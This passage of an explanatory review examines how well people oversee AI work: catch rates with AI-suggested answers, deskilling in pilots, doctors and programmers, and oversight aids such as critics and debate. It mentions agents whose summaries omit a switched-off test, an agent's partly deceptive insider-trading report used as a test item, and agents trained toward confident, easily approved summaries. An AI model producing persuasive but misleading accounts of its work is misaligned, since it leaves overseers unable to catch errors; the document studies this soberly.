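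The subtasks had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people caught 21.8% of Gemini's errors, down from 36.2%. Some of the errors that people no longer caught concerned safety directly. In one dataset, people judged whether a robot should carry out a detailed household plan. They judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly without help, compared with 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

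### Why the alternatives did not help

When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people seldom chose the right one. In the cases where they chose from Sonnet's list, they picked the right answer 11% of the time on questions about deceptive messages and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They didn't know how Sonnet had ranked the answers, so presumably its reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive.

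One question involved an AI agent that bought shares after repeated insider tips and then reported to its manager. The report mentioned the tips but said that the agent had not acted on them directly. According to the answer key, this was not deceptive, because the agent had disclosed the tips' role. All three people who answered without help agreed. Sonnet suggested that the message was deceptive because it was an attempt to hide the real basis for the trade, but also suggested the opposite answer because the agent had partly disclosed that basis. All three people who saw these suggestions chose "deceptive", although they were less confident than the people without help.

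Subtasks went wrong in a different way. Gemini was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but on questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of the subtasks. Most sessions had nothing left to answer, so people mainly reviewed what the model had written. When parts remained, the prefilled ones could still mislead. For one question, people had to name a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini had worked out the correct director but didn't show its final answer. It gave each of the three helpers a different starting fact, and they arrived at three different wrong directors.

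### How much human and AI mistakes overlap

Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlapped less with an AI model's than the mistakes of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, did with each other. This is a reason to keep a person checking an AI's work rather than give the job to a second AI. They measured the overlap with a correlation called φ (phi), which is 1 if two judges are right and wrong on exactly the same questions and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. φ was 0.60 for the two models, and about 0.41 for a model and people without help.

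A less accurate judge can be more useful as a check. In seven of the eight datasets, people without AI help corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. Someone who always knew which of two judges to believe would get 78 to 79% of the test questions right when choosing between a person and a model, and 74.9% when choosing between the two models.

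The suggested answers seem to have removed most of this advantage. The formula for the correlation is:

φ = [P(both right) − P(human right) × P(AI right)] / √[P(human right) × P(human wrong) × P(AI right) × P(AI wrong)]

The table's figures give a φ of about 0.39 for Sonnet and people without help, and about 0.62 for Sonnet and people who saw its suggested answers. The second figure is close to the overlap between Sonnet and Gemini, so people who had read Sonnet's suggestions were about as likely to share its mistakes as Gemini was.

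Even without help, the advantage is hard to use because nobody knows beforehand whether to believe the human or the AI. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for choosing between human and AI answers in each combination after seeing the results, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those from always using the better of the two.

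### Other explanations for the lower catch rate

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected the answers for each condition in separate rounds in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that participants were randomly assigned. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or effort. That could explain a small difference in accuracy, but it is a less convincing explanation for why people with either kind of help did better when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong.

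The answer keys may account for some of the drop. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets in which at least 90% of the answers were correct, so on some questions the model may have been right and the key wrong. A person who followed the model on such a question would seem to have missed an error. Shi and colleagues found a possible example in which people with help appeared to rely too much on a model's verdict that an agent was suspicious, but the agent's transcript did contain the data theft that the model described.

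In addition, the standard answers on two datasets came from models that could search the web, while the models giving help could not. On one of these datasets, a set of 300 factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points when people were given suggested answers. This more than accounts for the fall in overall accuracy, so the suggestions may have slightly improved people's scores on everything else.

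Most importantly for reviewers, nobody in this comparison read a summary. A summary could have a smaller effect than a suggested answer, because it may only describe what happened without giving a conclusion. It could also have a larger effect, because the suggestions offered alternatives, while the agent's page on the payment software gives a single version of the night's events. The participants were also not professional reviewers. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models often get wrong, so the 34.7% error rate doesn't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary work.

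### From a hidden defect to a repair

A low catch rate doesn't show where the checking failed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed people through each step of checking. Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, produced six short pieces of code with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six answers were correct, and two failed a set of automatic checks. The other two passed the checks despite a hidden defect, like the agent's code in the payment example. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. One of the 72 hidden-defect cases had no usable outcome, which left 71.

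| Step | Cases | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code had a hidden defect | 71 | |
| The participant made a check relevant to the task | 40 | 56% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so they fixed 28 in all, or 39%.

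In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did more than the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those the extra check was general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again would not necessarily expose this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

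Most of the losses came at this first step, when participants had to work out what could be wrong. A reviewer's knowledge therefore matters in deciding what to look for as well as in judging the evidence. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact percentages mean little, but the trend is consistent with checking code requiring many of the same skills as writing it. These results don't show whether programmers keep those skills after months of relying on agents.

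Participants who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 failed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was about as high when they had found the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had found it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

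Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that worked without an agent, so their results can't show that AI help makes people miss more defects. People might overlook just as many in a colleague's code. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another, so the overall figure of 39% depends on which tasks were used.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

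In the cockpit simulation, people watched more closely when the automation's reliability kept changing. Seeing a coding agent fail might likewise make people review its work more closely. Dissanayake and colleagues could test this because some of the agent's answers visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one of these failures, and in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

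If this result holds up, a single success is enough to make people less careful again. But only six participants contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all the orders, participants fixed about the same share of hidden defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

Participants improved more between the two halves of the experiment. After the first three tasks, they saw how their code had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed and they more often understood the results, though they were no more likely to make extra checks than before. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks, because every participant got the same feedback.

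### AI advice and "I don't know"

A reviewer can approve the payment code, reject it, or say "I can't tell yet", which is often the right answer for someone who has read only the summary. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say they don't know when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

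The AI was nearly always wrong. The researchers had chosen details that a model was unlikely to find in online text, and used a model (Step 3.5 Flash) that answered anyway. Since the AI's accuracy couldn't justify following it, the researchers could separate the effect of having advice from the benefit of having good advice.

| How people got the AI's advice | Money at stake? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
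|---|---|---|---|
| On request, from a live model | No | 36% | 6% |
| On request, from recorded answers | No | 44% | 3% |
| On request, and people rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| On request, and people rated their confidence | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| On request, with any payment rule repeated each time | No | 32% | 2% |
| On request, with any payment rule repeated each time | Yes | 41% | 8% |
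| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Part of this is unsurprising, since someone who has just read an answer has something to write down. But across the conditions without money at stake, people with AI answered more questions and got 9.2% right, against 27.5% for people without it, so the advice must also have replaced some correct answers that people knew or could have guessed.

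The most troubling result is that people were more confident with AI but less often right. Without AI and with no money at stake, they rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time, so as a group they judged their accuracy very well. With AI, their confidence was 75.9 and they were right 10% of the time. This is more extreme than the false wisdom that King Thamus predicted, because what his readers read was at least sometimes true.

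In the conditions with money at stake, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Answering therefore made money on average only when the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. People with AI were 73.5% confident, so answering seemed worthwhile to them, but they were right 17% of the time. Their average loss over the six questions would have been about 38 cents, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

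Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people say "I don't know" more often and AI to weaken that effect. The second prediction failed, because where money made people more cautious, it did so by a similar amount with and without AI. Money also led people to ask for the AI's advice less often, and those who had AI got more answers right. This fits an earlier finding the paper cites, that people rely less on automation when they are accountable for accuracy. Even so, people with AI and money at stake said "I don't know" no more than a fifth as often as people without AI.

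The participants answered trivia questions and had no log to consult. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not test an AI that is usually right, which is the kind most reviewers have. With such an AI, answering would be reasonable most of the time, so saying "I don't know" less often would be less of a mistake. It could still do harm when the AI is wrong, and the cockpit experiments suggest that people would be less likely to notice those cases after long experience with a steady system.

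## Does the skill of checking fade with long reliance on AI?

People who follow bad advice from an AI may still be able to do the task well without it. Most of the experiments on catch rates lasted a single session, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. King Thamus predicted that people would gradually lose an ability they stopped practising.

Suppose Tom knows how to read a test log but trusts the agent's summary and approves faulty code. The summary misled him, and he could have avoided the mistake by opening the log. If he then reads only summaries for five years and can no longer make sense of a log, he has lost a skill, which is deskilling. A colleague who joined last year and has only ever worked from summaries hasn't lost anything, because she never learned to read a log.

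To show deskilling, researchers have to test people without AI both before and after a period of relying on it. To show that a skill never formed, they have to compare people who learned with AI to people who learned without it, testing both groups unaided. A test in which people still have the AI can't show either. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, in which those with AI were 19% less likely to solve a management problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. Those workers had the AI during the test, so they may have done worse without having lost any knowledge of management.

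### Why automation might weaken its operators

The argument that automation causes deskilling is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made it about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches, taking over if something goes wrong.

Taking over from a computer requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle it like a beginner. The operator also needs to know how the process behaves. People develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute, and frequent use makes the knowledge easier to recall.

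The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to learn it, but an operator who has to act quickly in an emergency has no time for that. Emergencies also call for unusual actions, which take more skill than usual, but automation has left the operator with less.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and their employers still benefited from those skills, but their successors would never have had that practice. Many people who now review agents' code are like that first group, since they learned to program before agents could do it for them.

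Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill and attention, and did not measure operators before and after automation. The argument does not apply to operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice in their normal work. Skills are therefore most at risk when a system hardly ever fails, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

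### Pilots without the flight computer

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and works through a route the pilots enter beforehand.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the guidance display switched off. When all 16 flew an arrival that way, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one when using the autopilot, but there were too few pilots to show a clear difference.

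The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner and colleagues attribute the serious mistakes to pilots' failure to keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next.

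The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But five did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator gave a false reading, only nine of the 16 pilots worked out the cause. Similarly, a reviewer may sense that a log looks odd but not know what to compare it with.

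These results fit Bainbridge's argument, but they don't prove that automation had weakened the pilots' skills. Nobody had tested the pilots before they came to rely on the computer, and the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand. Keeping track of a flight without a map display may simply be harder than holding a course.

A 1971 study that Casner and colleagues built on gives better evidence of skill loss. Its researchers trained pilots to a good standard, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had declined surprisingly little, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Checking an agent's work is much more like these mental tasks than like steering.

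Pilots who use automation still fly, though, and can follow the route in their heads while the computer navigates. To find out whether they did, Casner and colleagues asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer and 5% of the time without it. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most also made the most navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors (0.56² ≈ 0.31). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following along lose the skill. But some pilots may be easily distracted and would have made more errors that day regardless of their past flying.

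### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the tool was on or off depending on the date of the examination.

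The researchers looked back at examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it.

| Period | AI tool | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
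| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. If the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, they missed them in about six more patients per 100 than they would have a few months earlier.

But nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the rate depends on the patients as well as on the doctors:

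P(doctor finds an adenoma) = P(patient has one) × P(doctor finds at least one, if the patient has any)

Suppose that 40% of the earlier patients had adenomas and that doctors found an adenoma in 71% of those patients (the figures are invented). The detection rate would be 28.4% (0.40 × 0.71). It would drop to 22.4% if the doctors' success fell to 56% (0.40 × 0.56), or if they were as good as ever but only 31.5% of the later patients had adenomas (0.315 × 0.71 ≈ 0.224).

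The mix of patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. The reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison, so the researchers could not fully adjust for such differences. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would matter if busier doctors hurried.

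The examinations with AI do not settle the question either. If the doctors had lost skill, the tool made up for about half of the loss. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the tool's effect was a 13% rise in detection over unaided examinations, not far from the rise of about 20% in a randomised trial of the same device.

Margondai and colleagues relay another criticism, that a genuine loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in the number of adenomas per examination or the detection of advanced growths. This criticism is less persuasive than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas did stay level, but doctors found so few that the study could have missed a substantial decline.

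Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. They averaged 28 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. That would be a change in habits, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

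In a published letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who have a tool to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about what they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field still needs good clinical studies to establish whether the effect is real.

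### Longer and larger studies

A three-year study in Japan found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI held steady. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept up a higher rate without it, while the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal but notes that the study covers a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI system.

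Neither study can settle the question, because neither randomly assigned doctors to work for months with or without AI. Still, three years is long enough for skills to fade, so the Japanese results make it less likely that AI inevitably causes a rapid decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study.

Budzyń and colleagues suggested that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors who did the comparison examinations had also been using AI and may have become worse without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, some of which received AI devices while others served as controls. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at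 the others. The devices therefore seem to help, and a decline among doctors in the control group is unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison doesn't show how well doctors who had the devices would do without them.

Some evidence of loss comes from outside medicine. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Forgetting is more plausible after ten years than after three months, but forgetting a routine is not the same as losing the judgement to tell whether the accounts are wrong.

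### Skills that never form

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill is firmer, because experimenters can randomly give AI to some learners and not to others. Tsipursky describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised as usual, some with a chatbot that could give them answers, and some with an AI tutor that encouraged them to work through the problems.

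| How students practised | Practice scores, compared with ordinary practice | Later exam without AI, compared with ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|
| With the unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| With the guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes. If the ordinary group had scored 60 out of 100 on the exam (an invented figure), the chatbot group would have scored about 50. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have expected the opposite. The guided tutor prevented the harm, but students who used it were no better at doing the mathematics themselves, even though their practice scores rose 127%.

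The students did worse on material they were still learning, so the experiment doesn't show that AI takes away established skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, found something similar among adults who already had professional skills. According to Lenharo, they asked 52 software engineers to complete a basic coding task. The engineers had to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others.

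The engineers with AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Reviewers need this ability most, and it may be the one AI help is most likely to affect. Programmers who work without AI have to fix their own mistakes, so they get practice at finding errors. An assistant that writes working code removes much of that practice. But the trial had 52 participants, who took the quiz straight after the task, so it can't show how long the gap lasts or whether it would close once the engineers had used the library for a few weeks.

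How people use the assistant also matters. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of programmers and students in which those who handed over the whole task lost conceptual understanding, while some other ways of working with AI preserved learning.

### People who kept what they gained

Some people work better on their own after using AI. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI writing tool showed people good examples of cover letters. These people put less effort into practising, yet later wrote better letters without help than people who had searched the web or received personal feedback from human editors. This is evidence against the view that people learn only through effort, because a good example can apparently teach them something while saving them effort.

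A study of 5,172 human customer support agents found a similar benefit at work. According to Tsipursky, an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, with especially large gains among the less skilled. During outages, agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up habits from the best ones. The evidence comes from one company and from unplanned outages, but it does concern unaided work, which is the right thing to measure.

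Kewenig and colleagues' own experiment is less relevant than it may seem. They gave some of 297 knowledge workers on-screen controls that helped them set goals and break down a writing task before an AI drafted the text. These workers wrote better briefs, even on the next task, when the controls were gone. But everyone still had the AI on that task, so these workers had become better at directing it.

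The largest body of contrary evidence comes from the reviews of classroom research on calculators, which found gains in both calculation and problem-solving. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while Bastani and colleagues' unrestricted chatbot could do that step too. A summary that covers both what happened and what it means is closer to the chatbot.

Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains why the support agents learned and the students did not. An agent can revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacts and apply the lesson in the next conversation, while a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. Tsipursky acknowledges that no study has yet tested this by varying the feedback. If this explanation is right, reviewers are poorly placed to learn, because someone who wrongly approves code may not hear about the fault for months, if ever,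 and many wrong approvals will look the same as correct ones.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues take Bainbridge's argument further and apply it to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work of supervising agents wears away the abilities it requires. Their argument has four main steps:

1. People who oversee agents mostly approve actions and read what the agent presents, so they have few occasions to look for evidence or build up knowledge themselves.
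2. Without that practice, their critical thinking, alertness and knowledge of the field weaken or never develop.
3. They therefore become worse at catching errors.
4. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If overseers approve work without much scrutiny, agents may come to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve, which weakens judgement further.

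The opening step describes many reviewers, but not all. A reviewer who traces faults through the log every day is practising, like Bainbridge's operators who dealt with frequent alarms. The pilots who kept their minds on the flight also made fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues' slogan is too broad, because the harm probably depends on how passive the oversight is. Also, most of the people in these studies were doing a task with AI help, not overseeing an agent that did it for them.

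The studies support the second step unevenly. Randomised experiments show that people can fail to develop a skill when AI does the work. The evidence that people lose established skills comes from the pilots who stopped flying for four months, the accountants and the disputed Polish result, while the Japanese study is evidence against it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The experiment had 54 participants, and Margondai and colleagues note that a published comment documents problems with its analysis. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) add that such findings describe brain activity during the task and do not establish lasting damage.

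Less skilled reviewers probably catch fewer errors, and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed more hidden defects than beginners. But none of these studies followed reviewers over months of relying on AI to see whether their catch rate fell. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop in the last step as a potential problem but don't measure it. The loop could operate even if no overseer lost any skill, because tired or hurried people also approve things too easily.

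Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it is not in itself evidence that people get worse at overseeing them over time.

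If AI mainly prevents new skills from forming, an organisation may not notice the problem for years. Its catch rate could hold up while its reviewers are people who learned to find faults without AI, then fall as they retire and people who have only worked with AI replace them.

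## Can AI help with checking replace the reviewer's own ability?

Reviewers who have always worked with AI may be worse at checking without it than the people they replace, but they will seldom have to. Few shop assistants can do long division in their heads, and customers still get the right change because the till works it out. If a reviewer with AI help catches more faults than an expert without it, an organisation could reasonably accept the loss of unaided skill.

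### The case for letting the skill go

Nobody can read every log in full, so the alternative to AI help is an expert who reads part of the log. Using the three chances invented earlier, an expert working alone has a catch rate of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28. Suppose an AI tool points to the suspicious entry and explains the problem, which raises the first two chances to 0.9 each, but years of relying on the tool have cut the reviewer's ability to recognise a fault from 0.8 to 0.6. The catch rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486, so the less skilled reviewer with the tool catches more faults than the expert working alone.

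The argument depends on whether real tools come anywhere near those figures. Researchers call the use of such tools scalable oversight, meaning that AI helps people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. Some evidence is encouraging. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants reported that an AI tool caught student mistakes they had overlooked. They also noticed that it tended to be too strict, so they could allow for that. Shi and colleagues found that help lowered the catch rate overall, but accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness.

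### Book summaries that people could check in parts

An early method dealt directly with summaries. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. Training required people to judge the model's summaries, but nobody could read a novel for every judgement. The researchers therefore divided the work:

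1. A program cut the book into passages, and the model summarised each one.
2. The program joined a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarised the group.
3. The model went on summarising groups of summaries until one summary covered the book.

People judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised in that step. Collecting judgements on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Someone who doubted a fact in the final summary could also often trace it back through the intermediate summaries to the original page.

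To test the finished model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the model's summaries. Just over 5% scored 6 out of 7, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Models now write much better, but that may not fix a problem with dividing the work, which is that each step can use only what the step below kept. Wu and colleagues describe small signs of love or resentment spread through a novel that together form a main theme but are each too minor for a chapter summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model, which had only that passage, reported a marriage proposal, but the wider chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance.

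Summaries of an agent's log could omit the switched-off test in the same way. If each of three rounds of summarising had a 0.7 probability (an invented figure) of keeping it, the final summary would include it with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. A person who checked only the later summaries against their inputs could find each one faithful, because an earlier summary had already left the test out.

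### Critics that look for flaws

Another method gives the reviewer a second AI output, a critique that lists possible flaws in the first. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. People then listed the flaws in a summary, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. Some also saw up to eight AI critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

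People with critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers included summaries in which the human writers had deliberately planted a flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of the listed flaws to be valid in both cases (71% with help and 73% without). Comments about missing content increased the most, which is encouraging for anyone worried about omissions. Even so, people with help missed more than half of the planted flaws.

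In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to computer code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded them and rated critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that a task required.

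Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, change or add to. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The reviewers therefore mostly helped by removing false alarms, which still takes some knowledge of code.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but it shows that the critic directed people to real errors. However, the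 code in these experiments was short, and the researchers did not test bugs spread over many lines, so an overnight log is a much harder case.

More recent AI critics also compare well with human ones. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), raters gave AI critiques of research questions an average quality score of 2.44 out of 3, and human critiques 1.53. The raters were four of the people who had built the system, so the size of the gap may be exaggerated.

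A good critique can also narrow what people look at. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. When people agree because they read the same critique, their agreement is a weaker check than if they had reached the same rating separately.

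### Two AIs and a judge who has not read the story

A critic works alone, so no one disputes the bugs it invents. Debate adds an opponent. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, while the judge had only the question and two possible answers. Each debater wrote up to 150 words in each of three rounds and could quote the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers had told to defend the correct answer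 half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate | Judge could read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

(The human figure in the last column comes from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expect it to be an underestimate for their questions.)

People who judged a debate did almost as well as people who had read the whole story. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. An agent defending its own summary is a single adviser with no opponent, so it is dangerous when it is persuasive but wrong.

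The result depends on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified evidence, the debater with the wrong answer could make up another story, and the judge could not tell. When human judges chose wrongly, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations. The researchers also selected their judges, training 30 people and keeping the best 21.

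*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic, and used weaker AI models as judges instead of humans. Debate beat a single adviser on every set. It also beat answering without help when only the debaters had the relevant article, but judges that could read the article did better still. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. These results suggest that a debate about a log is a fair substitute for reading the relevant pages only when the reviewer can't read them.

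### Newer tests with human judges

Recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, on which many held strong views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as past attempts to run supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to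 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

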